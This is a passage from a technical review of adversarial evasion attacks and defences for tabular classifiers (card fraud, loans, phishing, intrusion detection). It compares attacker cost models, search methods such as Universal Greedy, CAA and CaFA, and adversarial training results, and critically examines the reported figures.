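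*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2020) is an important exception. It gives each person their own reward r for a positive decision, which can be negative for someone who wants to avoid one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, some workers without paid leave preferred not to get tested because they feared losing income. If everyone has r = 1, the model reduces to ordinary strategic classification. If everyone wants the opposite of their true label and all rewards are the same size, it describes evasion attacks. Letting the size vary gives a utility-bounded attacker with a margin of zero. The idea of individual gains therefore predates the work of Kireev and colleagues, who turned it into practical attacks and defences.

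Sundaram and colleagues studied how much data a defender needs to learn a good linear classifier in this setting. If the cost of a change is the same wherever it starts, varied rewards don't cause a problem. If the cost depends on the starting row, as it does with piggybacking, their measure of the problem's difficulty can become infinite with only two features. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that the piggybacking formula itself makes learning impossible, but it suggests that a more realistic cost function can make it harder to guarantee a good defence.

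### Costs to the defender

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses "cost" differently, to mean the harm that a model's mistake does to whoever runs it. The defender fills in a cost matrix, whose entry C_jk gives the harm when an attacker makes the model classify an input from class j as class k. For a malware detector, accepting a malicious program should have a higher cost than blocking a harmless one.

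Zhang and Evans still limit the attacker with an L-infinity bound, but their training objective gives more weight to more harmful mistakes. They tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs, using cost matrices they designed themselves because neither dataset has an obvious security application. The method substantially reduced the errors those matrices penalized while keeping roughly the same accuracy.

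A cost matrix is less useful for fraud when amounts vary, because it gives every mistake of the same kind the same weight. With two classes, it can penalize missed fraud more than a blocked customer, but a missed $25 payment counts as much as a missed $2,000 payment. A defender could divide fraud into several classes by amount, but utility-bounded training is more direct because it gives each row its own gain.

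The defender's loss and the attacker's gain are often similar. If a thief takes $2,000 and the bank refunds the customer, the bank loses roughly what the thief gains. They can also differ widely, as when malware earns its author very little but shuts down a hospital. The attacker's gain helps predict which attacks will happen, and the defender's loss determines which ones matter most. A later paper on cost matrices, *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), conflates the two by treating a zero entry as a sign that attackers have little incentive to cause that mistake. An error that doesn't matter to the defender may still benefit an attacker.

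### When the attacker can change the gain

The formula for a separate budget, ε(x) = g(x) − τ, applies only when the attacker cannot change the gain. Kireev and colleagues assume this in all their main experiments and relax the assumption in one additional test. In practice, a fraudster whose $2,000 payment looks suspicious could try $1,500 instead, which would lower the gain.

If a change can only reduce the gain, the defender can count the reduction as a cost. Rearranging the original constraint without assuming a constant gain gives

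c(x, x′) + [g(x) − g(x′)] ≤ g(x) − τ

The term in brackets is the money the attacker gives up, $500 in this example. The budget on the right stays the same. Hardt and colleagues apply the same idea to spam, counting the value a spammer loses as a cost. For example, deleting a link to malware takes no effort but makes the message less useful to the spammer. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method was more accurate than a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs had substantial errors.

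This approach fails when the attacker can increase the gain, because the term in brackets becomes negative and can offset the cost of the change. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that falsifies its annual report to make its earnings per share look higher. The gain is the higher reported earnings, which attract investors. The company also wants a lower M-score, a measure that investors and regulators use to detect manipulated accounts. The M-score combines eight financial ratios, and a value above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

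Raff and colleagues worked with accountants and a lawyer to determine which items a company could plausibly falsify together. A fake sale, for example, adds the same amount to revenue and to the money customers owe. The attack can change each item by at most a set percentage. Raising earnings tends to raise the M-score, so ordinary PGD usually achieves one goal at the expense of the other. Their method repeatedly checks which goal is doing worse and concentrates on that one.

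The test used 979 annual reports from 402 companies that had committed fraud. An attack counted as successful if it raised earnings and lowered the M-score.

| Largest change to any item | Success, new method | Success, PGD on earnings alone | Average change in earnings | Average change in M-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 13% | +33% | −9% |
| 10% | 61% | 12% | +43% | −12% |
| 20% | 66% | 11% | +52% | −14% |
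| 40% | 64% | 9% | +58% | −16% |

The last two columns are for the new method. It also worked reasonably well against a fraud model it hadn't targeted. When the attack targeted only one model, 27% to 37% of the altered reports had higher earnings and lower scores on both models. The share rose to 43% to 63% when the attack targeted both.

Raff and colleagues summarise their results by saying that a company could inflate its earnings by 100% to 200% about half the time. This is well above the averages. They also measure change in an unusual way, dividing it by the average size of the old and new values. Doubling earnings from $1 to $2 a share therefore counts as a 67% increase, and turning any loss into any profit counts as exactly 200%, even if both are only a cent. A company also doesn't have to bring its M-score below −1.78 to count as a success. Lowering it from −1.0 to −1.2 is enough,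 although both scores suggest manipulation.

The attack includes a gain but no cost for each change, since the limit on the percentage change to each item works much like an L-infinity limit. Under its assumptions, no increase in earnings can make up for a higher M-score. A utility-bounded company would accept a somewhat greater risk of investigation if the extra earnings were large enough. That risk would also depend on auditors and journalists, whom Raff and colleagues leave out of their simulation.

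## How is a cheap and feasible evasion found?

An attacker needs a row that the classifier accepts, that fits the attacker's budget and that could exist in reality. Trying every possible row works only when there are few. In HomeCredit an applicant can change 28 features, and even if each had only two possible values, every application would have about 268 million versions. PGD avoids trying them all by following a gradient, but it needs a neural network, and its steps can end between two categories. Kireev and colleagues search a graph instead, as Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues did in *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018).

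### A graph of possible rows

Each node of the graph is a feasible row, and an edge joins two rows that differ in exactly one feature. The edge's weight is the cost of that change. In IEEE-CIS, for example, changing the device of a card transaction costs $0.10, and changing the card type costs $20. Costs are additive, so changing several features costs the sum of the weights along the shortest path between the original row and the changed one.

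The search starts at the original row and computes a row's neighbours only when it reaches that row, so it doesn't have to build the whole graph. Because it needs only a score from the classifier, it works on decision trees as well as neural networks.

Numeric features have too many values to list, so Kireev and colleagues restrict them to a grid. A coarser grid makes the search faster, but the search can miss a cheaper evasion between two grid points. In HomeCredit, each extra dollar of stated income costs $1. If an applicant needs to add $1,100 and the grid moves in steps of $1,000, the smallest sufficient change on the grid is $2,000, which costs $900 more than necessary.

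### The cheapest route

Uniform-cost search finds the lowest-cost evasion on the graph. It keeps a list of rows it has reached but not yet tested, with the total cost of each.

1. Put the original row on the list at a cost of zero.
2. Take the cheapest row off the list and submit it to the classifier.
3. If the classifier makes the decision the attacker wants, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the row's neighbours to the list with their total costs, and go back to step 2.

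The search tests rows in order of increasing cost, so the cost of the first row that passes is the minimal evasion cost m(x), as far as the grid allows. If the search tests every row within the budget and none passes, no evasion on the graph is within the budget.

The drawback is the number of rows the search has to test. Suppose a loan applicant can succeed only by forging a diploma for $1,000. Even with two values per feature and no change to stated income, about four million combinations of the cheaper changes in HomeCredit cost less than $1,000, and the search has to test them all before it tries the diploma.

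### The largest change in score per dollar

Universal Greedy, the attack that Kireev and colleagues propose, gives up the guarantee in return for speed. At each step it scores all the neighbours of the current row and moves to the one that improves the score most per dollar. For a fraudster, who wants a lower fraud score, it picks the neighbour t of the current row v with the highest value of

(f(v) − f(t)) / c(v, t)

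It ignores any row that would exceed the budget, and stops when it moves to a row that passes.

Here is an invented example with the IEEE-CIS prices. The detector flags any transaction that scores above 0.5.

| Changes | Total cost | Fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.80 |
| Device | $0.10 | 0.74 |
| Email | $0.20 | 0.82 |
| Device and email | $0.30 | 0.76 |
| Card | $20.00 | 0.45 |
| Device and card | $20.10 | 0.40 |

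Uniform-cost search tests the first five rows in order and stops at the card, which costs $20. Universal Greedy first compares the three single changes by how much each lowers the score per dollar. A new device lowers it by 0.06 for $0.10, or 0.6 per dollar. A new card lowers it by 0.35 for $20, or 0.0175 per dollar. A new email address raises it. The attacker therefore changes the device, but the transaction still doesn't pass, so the attacker also buys the card. The total is $20.10, and the new device was unnecessary. Universal Greedy scored the card alone at the first step, but it only stops at a row it has moved to.

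The same short-sightedness can waste much more than ten cents. Suppose instead that a new email address alone would lower the score to 0.49 and a new device alone would lower it to 0.62. The device still gives the larger drop per dollar, so the attacker changes it first. If the two together look suspicious and score 0.70, only changing the card helps after that. The attacker pays $20.10 when 20 cents would have been enough.

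### Results on undefended models

Kireev and colleagues attacked three models, which were logistic regression, boosted decision trees and TabNet, a neural network for tabular data. They counted only rows that the model had classified correctly before the attack. They also tried increasing the beam size, the number of best candidates kept at each step, from 1 to 10 and 100. The table gives the success rates on IEEE-CIS, averaged over the three models.

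| Most the attacker will spend | Beam size 1 (Universal Greedy) | Beam size 10 | Beam size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 45.32% | 45.32% | 45.32% |
| $30 | 56.57% | 56.01% | 56.53% |
| The value of the transaction | 56.22% | 55.65% | 56.18% |
| No limit | 68.20% | 56.01% | 56.53% |

A $10 budget can't cover a new card, so every successful evasion with that budget cost 30 cents or less. Being able to buy a card added only about 11 percentage points to the success rate. Most of the vulnerability in this experiment therefore comes from changes that almost any fraudster could afford.

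The results with no spending limit don't fit the rest. Kireev and colleagues say that success rates for all beam sizes are within a percentage point of each other, but this holds only when spending is limited. With no limit, Universal Greedy is about 12 points ahead. A $30 budget already covers every possible change, so removing the limit should not alter the success rate, and for beam sizes of 10 and 100 it doesn't. Two other ways of ranking candidates that they tested also have different success rates without the limit, both lower than at $30. An error or a different set-up for the unlimited runs is more likely than a real advantage for the narrowest search, so the 56.57% figure is safer to quote.

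On TwitterBot, Universal Greedy succeeded on 80.24% of rows with a budget of $1,000 and 85.35% with $10,000. Success fell to 21.63% when the cost could not exceed the gain, with each follower valued at $1, so most of the evasions possible within those budgets cost more than they were worth.

Kireev and colleagues compared the greedy evasions with the cheapest ones, found by uniform-cost search. On TabNet, Universal Greedy's evasions cost 1.03 times the minimum on average. Over all three models, the average was 1.80 times the minimum and the median was 1, so at least half of the evasions were as cheap as possible. A few cost more than 100 times the minimum. At IEEE-CIS prices, this can only happen when the attacker buys a card but a change costing 20 cents or less would have worked. If every other evasion were optimal, fewer than one such mistake in a hundred would raise the average to 1.80.

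They also compared Universal Greedy on TabNet with a version of PGD that used an L1 norm weighted by the prices and converted the result back into real categories. Universal Greedy succeeded more often and at lower cost for every budget, even when PGD took 1,000 steps. As they acknowledge, this isn't a direct comparison with an earlier attack, because none used the same kind of cost. IEEE-CIS also suits the graph search unusually well, because the attacker can change only three features, all categorical.

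The average profit from a successful attack on IEEE-CIS ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. Attacks on TabNet were the most profitable and succeeded on nearly every test row. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model classified only 62% of transactions correctly even without an attack.

On HomeCredit, the average profit was between $400,000 and $600,000. These figures are inflated because they count the whole loan as gain. The profits on both datasets also don't account for the search, which can take thousands of queries to the model for one evasion. A fraudster who submitted thousands of trial payments to a bank would probably attract attention.

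### Real objects and feature vectors

The graph search guarantees a realistic row only if every node is realistic. Kireev and colleagues allow any positive value for a numeric feature and any listed value for a categorical one, and treat the features as independent. This works for a card and a device, but not for features that depend on each other, such as the address features in HomeCredit.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) distinguished the problem space, which contains real objects such as web pages, programs or loan applications, from the feature space, which contains the rows of numbers and categories that a classifier reads. Software can easily extract features from a web page, but a row of features may not correspond to any page. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector that reads the percentages of empty links and of links to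 other sites. An attack could set the first to 100% and the second to 20%, and the detector might accept this row even though nobody could build a page with those features.

One way to find a feasible evasion is to change the objects directly, which guarantees that the results are real objects. Researchers have done this with malware, PDF files and phishing pages. But each kind of object needs its own attack, even when a similar one already exists. The alternative is to search the feature space and add rules that exclude impossible rows. Kireev and colleagues regard their framework as an example of this approach, with the feasible set containing the rules.

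### The effect of even simple rules

In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with and without rules on a network intrusion detector. The detector was a set of boosted decision trees that used four features: bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, protocol and connection state. The last two are categorical. Before any attack, the detector correctly classified 99.3% of the 1,000 test connections.

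HopSkipJump, an attack from image research that needs only the model's decisions, changed 81.8% of the predictions. Most of the rows it altered were invalid, and some columns that should contain only 0 or 1 held values as high as 247,739. After Silva and colleagues added a step that rounds whole-number features and leaves exactly one category active, HopSkipJump changed 42.9% of the predictions.

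They also calculated an adjusted rate, which gives less weight to altered rows that are invalid or far from the original. The adjustment reduced the unconstrained result from 81.8% to 0.12% and left the constrained result at 42.9%. A fourth attack configuration, A2PM, accounts for the data's distribution and needs no repair step. It changed 89.2% of the predictions and took less than a fifth of a second, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes.

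Silva and colleagues combine the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100, with higher scores better. In the worst case, the detector scored 13 against the attacks that follow the rules and 73 against those that don't. The gap is partly due to A2PM, which is only in the rule-following group. Without it, their formula gives that group a score of about 55. The 73 also depends on the adjustment for invalid rows. If those rows counted in full, the score would be about 12, almost the same as for the valid attacks, but the impossible rows would be the reason it was so low. An attack that ignores the rules can therefore make the same model look very weak or fairly strong, depending on how the tester counts the impossible rows.

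The rules in this test mostly concern one feature at a time. Silva and colleagues leave further rules about dependencies between features to future work, and those are harder to enforce.

### Penalties for broken rules

*A unified framework for adversarial attack and defense in constrained feature space* (2022) introduced two attacks that handle such dependencies, C-PGD and MoEvA2. Three of its five authors later improved on them. As Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, explain, the rules can fix a feature, limit its range, specify its type or relate it to other features. C-PGD turns each rule into a penalty, which is zero when the row obeys the rule and grows as the row moves further from obeying it. For example, a web address can't contain more digits than characters, so the penalty could be the number of digits in excess. The attack then uses PGD to maximise

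ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ω_i)

where h(x) is the model's output and ω_i is the i-th rule. The weakness is that PGD can accept a larger penalty in return for a larger loss. It may finish with a row that fools the model and breaks a rule, or one that obeys every rule and fools nobody.

MoEvA2 uses a genetic algorithm for the same goals. It keeps a population of altered rows, varies them at random, and selects those that do better at fooling the model, obeying the rules and staying close to the original. It needs the model's output probabilities but no gradient. It is usually more successful than C-PGD, but slower.

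Simonetto and colleagues improved the gradient attack with CAPGD, which shortens its steps when progress stalls, uses momentum from earlier steps, and starts once from the original row and once from a random row nearby. After each step, it recalculates features that other features determine, such as a column that must equal the sum of two others. Their full attack, CAA, runs CAPGD on every row and then runs MoEvA2 on the rows where CAPGD failed.

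They tested these attacks on five neural network designs and four datasets, with a limit of 0.5 on the L2 distance. The table covers four of the twenty combinations and shows the percentage of rows that the model still classified correctly. An invalid row counted as a failure for the attacker.

| Data and model | No attack | C-PGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
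| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Phishing addresses, TabNet | 93.4 | 88.5 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

C-PGD had almost no effect, so a tester who relied on it would have judged all four models robust. The gradient attacks also had no effect on any model for the botnet traffic dataset, which has 360 rules, although MoEvA2 reduced TabNet's accuracy there to zero. CAA had the best or joint best result in 19 of the 20 combinations and was up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone.

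Simonetto and colleagues also tested BF*, a graph search from the same line of work as Universal Greedy. It was usually weaker and slower. On hospital data with TabNet, BF* took 10,472 seconds and left accuracy at 73.1%, while CAA took 25 seconds and reduced it to 5.3%. The test was difficult for BF*, which couldn't handle relations between features and had to work with an L2 limit instead of prices. The result still suggests that Universal Greedy's success on three categorical features won't carry over to large tables with many dependencies.

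CAA, by contrast, finds rows that obey the rules and lie close to the original, but it doesn't account for their cost. A person also has to write the rules.

### CaFA and rules from the data

Ben-Tov and colleagues built CaFA to handle both the rules and the cost automatically. It works in three stages and needs full access to the neural network it attacks.

The first stage looks for denial constraints, a type of rule from database research. Each one lists conditions that can't all be true of a pair of rows. For example, a rule might forbid two bank clients from having the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes from the last campaign. To test an altered row, CaFA compares it with a real one from the training data. If the real client had no earlier contacts and an "unknown" outcome, the rule excludes any altered client with no earlier contacts and a known outcome. The mining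 program allows each rule a violation rate of up to 1%, so a few odd records don't eliminate a useful rule. CaFA keeps about 5,000 of the highest-ranked rules.

Good rules should accept real rows and reject impossible ones. On a dataset of bank clients, 88.3% of real test rows satisfied all the rules mined by CaFA. To test whether the rules reject impossible rows, Ben-Tov and colleagues took rows that satisfied them and altered each one to violate one of four handwritten constraints on the data. The mined rules rejected 75.1% of the altered rows. An older method, Valiant's algorithm, produced 51,000 rules that accepted 99.1% of real rows but rejected only 7.9% of the altered ones. CaFA's rules are a clear improvement, although they wrongly reject more real rows.

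The second stage is TabPGD, a version of PGD for mixed features. It scales each step to the range of the feature and rounds integer features to whole numbers. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over successive steps and switches to the category with the largest total, so the row always contains a real category. CaFA then repeats the attack, each time freezing the changed feature that contributed least, until the attack no longer works. This removes unnecessary changes like those Universal Greedy makes.

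In the third stage, a constraint solver adjusts the row until it obeys the mined rules. The solver may change up to half of the features, but searches for the smallest number needed. These adjustments can undo the evasion. On a phishing dataset, they raised the share of rows that obeyed the rules from 49.6% to 93.3%, but reduced the share that fooled the model from 94.0% to 63.5%.

The next table shows the percentage of altered rows that both fooled a standard neural network and satisfied the mined rules. All three attacks had access to those rules.

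| Dataset | CaFA | MoEvA2 | C-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages | 58.5% | 43.5% | 3.4% |
| Bank clients | 27.3% | 8.8% | 10.9% |
| Adult (census) | 32.4% | 20.5% | 25.4% |

CaFA changed an average of three to four of the 10 to 13 features in each row. On the phishing and bank data, MoEvA2 changed fewer features, but by much larger amounts. CaFA did better than MoEvA2 on TabNet by 5 to 13 points.

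Changing fewer features helped even without the mined rules. On the phishing data, TabPGD alone produced usable evasions for 19.3% of rows, and freezing unimportant features raised this to 47.4%. The original row usually satisfies the rules already, so an attacker who changes fewer features is less likely to break them.

### A test on real phishing pages

All of these percentages depend on rules that CaFA itself mined, so Ben-Tov and colleagues also tried to build the altered objects. They collected 11 phishing pages from the public archive PhishTank, all of which their detector had caught. They ran the attacks on each page's features, then tried to edit its address and HTML by hand to match.

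In one case, CaFA called for lengthening a page's address from 112 to 113 characters, using one fewer digit in it, and adding a function that sends email. The function was placed in code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer caught it.

The best versions of the attack succeeded on six of the 11 pages, or about 55%. Plain PGD and an attack with Valiant's rules did worse. But CaFA did no better with its mined rules than without them, as long as it kept the number of changed features small. The mined rules covered simple facts, such as that an address can't have more digits than characters, but not subtler relations between the percentages of different kinds of links. A row that the solver had adjusted to satisfy the mined rules could therefore still break one of these relations.

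Eleven pages are too few to rank attacks that differ by only a page or two. The test does show that satisfying thousands of mined rules doesn't guarantee that a page can be built. The rates in the table above therefore measure agreement with the mined rules, and only indirectly what a phisher could do.

### Is an automatic cost really a cost?

Ben-Tov and colleagues object that hand-set prices, like those of Kireev and colleagues, don't transfer from one application to another. CaFA instead uses two quantities that a program can calculate from any table. The first is a standardised L-infinity norm:

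max |δ_i| / R_i

Here δ_i is the change in feature i, R_i is the size of that feature's range, and the maximum covers only features with a natural order. In most of the experiments, the attack could change each of these features by at most one thirtieth of its range. The second quantity is the L0 count of changed features, which CaFA tries to minimize. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the first quantity as a stand-in for how much effort each change takes, and the second for how many kinds of effort the attacker needs.

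The phishing pages offer some support for this. A small change to an address takes a few keystrokes, while a large one might require a new domain. Editing one kind of link is also easier than editing several interdependent parts of a page. But nobody recorded how many hours or dollars each page took.

On IEEE-CIS, the automatic cost would have the same flaw as an unweighted norm. None of the three features has a natural order, so the L-infinity part is always zero and the cost depends only on the number of features changed. An attacker who minimised that number would buy a $20 card rather than change both the device and the email address for 30 cents.

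In the cost-bounded attacker model, the L0 count is an additive cost function that assigns every feature the same cost, and the L-infinity limit only shrinks the feasible set. The automatic cost is therefore another norm, though it suits mixed data better than most. It is a sensible default when nobody knows what each feature costs to change. It can't describe a utility-bounded attacker, because a count of two changed features can't be subtracted from a $267 payment.

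With a small modification, CaFA could use real costs: before choosing which feature to freeze, it could divide each feature's contribution by the cost of changing it, much as Universal Greedy does. That would require the list of costs that Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted to avoid.

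## How is a neural network trained against a budgeted or profit-seeking attacker?

Adversarial training needs a new attack on every training row in each pass through the data, because each update to the model can close one evasion and open another. Kireev and colleagues report that their graph search takes 1 to 10 seconds per row. At that speed, attacking 100,000 rows one at a time would take between 28 hours and 12 days per pass. 400 passes, the number they used to train their fraud models, would take between 15 months and 13 years.

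PGD is far quicker, because each step needs only one gradient calculation and the defender can run it on thousands of rows at once. Kireev and colleagues use 20 steps on batches of 2,048 rows. But PGD needs a continuous region to search, and the affordable versions of a card transaction are separate points, so Kireev and colleagues train against a larger, continuous region that contains all of them.

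### Pricing rows that can't exist

The first step encodes each row x as a vector x̄. Numeric features usually stay as they are, and categorical features become one-hot columns. PGD will pass through vectors that describe no real row, so these need a cost too. The relaxed cost c̄ has to meet one condition, which is that it never exceeds the real cost:

c̄(x̄, x̄′) ≤ c(x, x′)

Every row within the attacker's budget then stays within it after encoding. The region therefore includes every possible attack, though the defender may also train against impossible ones.

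For a categorical feature i, the relaxed cost is

m_i × ½‖x̄_i − x̄_i′‖₁

where m_i is the price of the cheapest change to that feature. Switching from Visa to MasterCard gives an L1 distance of 2. Half of that is 1, so the switch costs the full $20.

Using the lowest price for every change overstates what the attacker can do. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) later looked up prices for individual email domains in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*. A yahoo.com address cost $0.12, while an earthlink.net address cost about $50 because it required buying internet service. The formula above would assign $0.12 to both. This simplification did no harm in the original experiments on IEEE-CIS, the card fraud data, because every change of email domain there cost $0.20.

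The cost of changing a numeric feature isn't always proportional to the size of the change, as with the credit scores in HomeCredit, the home-loan data. The defender can handle some of these costs by re-encoding the feature. Replacing a score x with log₂(1 − x) turns scores of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 into −1, −2 and −3, so each piggybacking operation covers a distance of exactly 1 and costs $10,000. The same method works for any cost of the form K|ψ(x) − ψ(x′)|, with ψ(x) as the encoding. Kireev and colleagues also give an example with an exponential cost, but they use the inverse of ψ as the encoding, which would give the wrong cost.

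### A region that PGD can search

The second step makes the region convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Any point outside then has a single nearest point inside, so PGD always knows where to return. The region consists of all changes δ with a relaxed cost of at most ε, where the relaxed cost is

c̄(x̄, x̄ + δ) = Σ ½ m_i ‖δ_i‖₁ + Σ (u_j [δ_j]₊ + d_j [−δ_j]₊)

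The first sum covers the categorical features and the second covers the numeric ones. [t]₊ equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise, so u_j is the price of raising feature j by one unit and d_j is the price of lowering it by one unit. If overstating income costs $1 per dollar and understating it costs 10 cents per dollar, then overstating it by $300 costs $300 and understating it by $300 costs $30. Both prices can vary between rows.

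The training problem is then

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of ℓ(f_θ(x̄ + δ), y) ], subject to c̄(x̄, x̄ + δ) ≤ ε

where θ stands for the network's parameters. The training loop is the same as in ordinary adversarial training with PGD, except for the projection. If a row's change costs more than ε, the program returns it to the nearest change that costs ε.

The region contains many points that aren't real rows. A real fraudster with $10 can't buy a $20 card, but the simulated one can pay for half of it and submit (0.5, 0.5), which is half Visa and half MasterCard, or (1, 1), which is both at once. The cost constraint also doesn't keep the columns between 0 and 1. A $30 budget allows a total change of 600 in the device columns, although switching devices takes a change of only 2. At the step size Kireev and colleagues use, 20 steps could change those columns by at most 60 in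 total, but that would still put their values far outside the range of a real transaction.

### How the projection works

Suppose PGD produces a change of (3, 2) to two numeric features. Changing the first costs $1 per unit and changing the second costs $2 per unit, so the change costs $3 + $4 = $7, which exceeds the $4 budget.

The projection reduces each change in proportion to its price. If w_i is the price of feature i, the new change is

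δ_i* = sign(δ_i) × max(|δ_i| − λw_i, 0)

with λ just large enough to meet the budget. In this example, the changes become 3 − λ and 2 − 2λ, so their cost is

(3 − λ) + 2(2 − 2λ) = 7 − 5λ

Setting this equal to 4 gives λ = 0.6 and a change of (2.4, 0.8), which costs $2.40 + $1.60 = $4. Shrinking both changes by the same proportion would also meet the budget, but the result, about (1.71, 1.14), would be further from the original proposal.

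With a budget of $1, the same calculation gives λ = 1.2 and would push the second change below zero. The projection therefore cancels that change and recalculates λ for the first feature alone, which gives (1, 0). In general, the projection first removes the changes that are smallest relative to their price. A change to an expensive feature remains only if it raises the loss enough for PGD to keep increasing it.

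Increases and decreases can have different prices, and the program needs to have the right prices before it can project. Kireev and colleagues prove that the projection never turns an increase into a decrease or the reverse. The program can therefore select each price based on the direction of the proposed change, then use a standard method for weighted L1 limits.

The published pseudocode omits the absolute value signs in the formula for δ_i*, so implementing it as written would cancel every decrease in a feature's value. It also omits the factor of ½ for categorical features, which would make a $20 card cost $40.

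### A separate budget for each row

Training against a utility-bounded attacker uses the same network, loss and projection. The only difference is that each row's own budget replaces ε:

ε(x) = [g(x) − τ]₊

With a margin of $50, a $267 transaction gets a budget of $217. A $25 transaction gets a budget of zero, so the network trains on it unaltered.

On IEEE-CIS, this amounts to choosing which transactions to defend. All the possible changes together cost $20.30, so with a $50 margin a real fraudster can afford every change on a payment of $70.30 or more and none on a payment below $50.10. The cost of each change matters only for payments between these amounts. Lowering the margin mostly adds transactions to the defended group.

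When increases and decreases have the same price, the region around each row is a weighted L1 ball, the set of changes whose weighted L1 norm is within a limit. This defence therefore differs from norm-bounded training in where the weights and limits come from. Kireev and colleagues didn't train a network with an unpriced norm for comparison, so we can't tell from their results how much the prices contribute.

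### The accuracy that a defence has to beat

Defended models usually lose some accuracy because they rely less on the features that an attacker can change. To judge whether the loss is worthwhile, Kireev and colleagues compare defended models with an undefended model and a masked-feature baseline, in which every feature the attacker can change is set to zero during training and testing. No attacker in their threat model can evade this baseline, so a defended model that is less accurate has no advantage over it.

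They tested their defences only on TabNet, the neural network from the attack experiments, using the IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit datasets. They left out TwitterBot because masking hardly reduced accuracy there. Random guessing gives about 0.50 accuracy on both remaining datasets.

| | IEEE-CIS | HomeCredit |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.755 | 0.680 |
| Masked-feature baseline | 0.685 | 0.556 |
| Cost-bounded, by budget | $1: 0.73; $3: 0.72; $10: 0.69; $30: 0.66 | $10: 0.68; $100: 0.67; $300: 0.67; $1,000: 0.67; $4,000: 0.63 |
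| Utility-bounded, by margin | $500: 0.75; $200: 0.73; $100: 0.70; $50: 0.69; $20: 0.69; $10: 0.66; $0: 0.68 | $1m: 0.68; $800,000: 0.66; $600,000: 0.61; $400,000: 0.60; $300,000: 0.57 |

The undefended IEEE-CIS model used in the attack scored 0.77, slightly above the 0.755 in the table. Masking does much more damage on HomeCredit because it removes 28 of the 33 features, so a defence has more room to help there.

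The IEEE-CIS models trained with a $30 budget, a $10 margin and a $0 margin all fall below the masked-feature baseline, though part of the small gap for the $0 margin may be due to rounding. Accuracy should fall as the margin gets stricter, but the model with a $0 margin is two points more accurate than the one with a $10 margin. Differences of a point or two may therefore be due to chance in training.

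The cost-bounded models on IEEE-CIS suggest that the oversized region also reduces accuracy. Whether a real fraudster has $1, $3 or $10, they can change only the device and the email address, for 30 cents. If the simulated attacker faced the same limits, the models trained for these three budgets should be about equally accurate, but accuracy falls from 0.73 to 0.69 across them. At least part of that loss probably comes from training against impossible changes, such as buying half a card.

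### When the defender guesses the attacker correctly

Kireev and colleagues tested the trained networks with their graph attack, which uses real categories instead of the relaxed ones used in training. The attack is greedy, and they limited it to 100 iterations on HomeCredit and 100,000 on IEEE-CIS. It can miss evasions, so the true success rates may be higher than the measured ones.

Cost-bounded training worked against cost-bounded attackers on both datasets. Attackers had substantial success and profit only when they spent more than the defender had assumed. They made a large profit when the defender greatly underestimated their budget, for example by assuming $10 when the attacker had $1,000.

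The IEEE-CIS part of this result can't show whether protection closely follows the assumed budget. The attackers had budgets of $1, $3, $10, $30 or no limit, but in effect these differ only in whether the fraudster can buy a card.

Utility-bounded training also reduced the success and profit of utility-bounded attackers on both datasets. On IEEE-CIS, a fraudster could succeed only by seeking a profit smaller than the training margin. In their conference talk, Kireev and colleagues call the models with margins of $0 to $50 the strongest. Those four models have accuracies between 0.66 and 0.69, so the masked-feature baseline, at 0.685, does about as well or better and can't be evaded. Larger margins are more useful in practice. With a $200 margin, the model keeps an accuracy of 0.73 but does not protect smaller payments.

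HomeCredit provides the best evidence for this method. With a margin of $1 million, the success rate of attacks fell by 40% and accuracy was 0.68, the same as with no defence. Kireev and colleagues don't say whether 40% means percentage points or a proportion of the original rate. Either way, the improvement is large, especially since training at this margin alters only applications for loans over $1 million. The network must have learned something from those rows that also protects the rest.

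On HomeCredit, models trained with stricter margins (below $500,000) didn't fully stop attackers who wanted larger profits than that. These attackers have smaller budgets than the ones simulated in training, so a network that had learned the task perfectly would have stopped them.

### When the guess is wrong

A defender often won't know whether attackers have a fixed budget or adjust their spending to the reward. Kireev and colleagues therefore also tested each defended model against the kind of attacker it wasn't trained against.

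Utility-bounded training made models more robust to cost-bounded attackers than no defence did on both datasets, and robustness improved as the margin got stricter. The effect was stronger on HomeCredit, where even high margins gave significant protection. Attackers could still raise their success rate by spending more, and on HomeCredit spending more could also raise their profit.

The reverse, cost-bounded training against utility-bounded attackers, was less successful. On IEEE-CIS it protected the model, and larger budgets helped more, but at the largest, $30, the model became less accurate than the masked-feature baseline. On HomeCredit there was little improvement over the undefended model, and training with a $4,000 budget raised the attacker's utility.

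That last result may be less bad than it sounds, because it averages profit over successful attacks only. Suppose fraudsters attempt 90 payments of $200 and 10 of $2,000, at negligible cost. If all of them succeed, the total profit is $38,000 and the average is $380. A defence that stops every small payment raises the average to $2,000 but reduces the total to $20,000. The $4,000 model could similarly have stopped attacks on small loans and missed those on large ones. A lender would need the total loss as well as the average to know whether the defence had made things worse.

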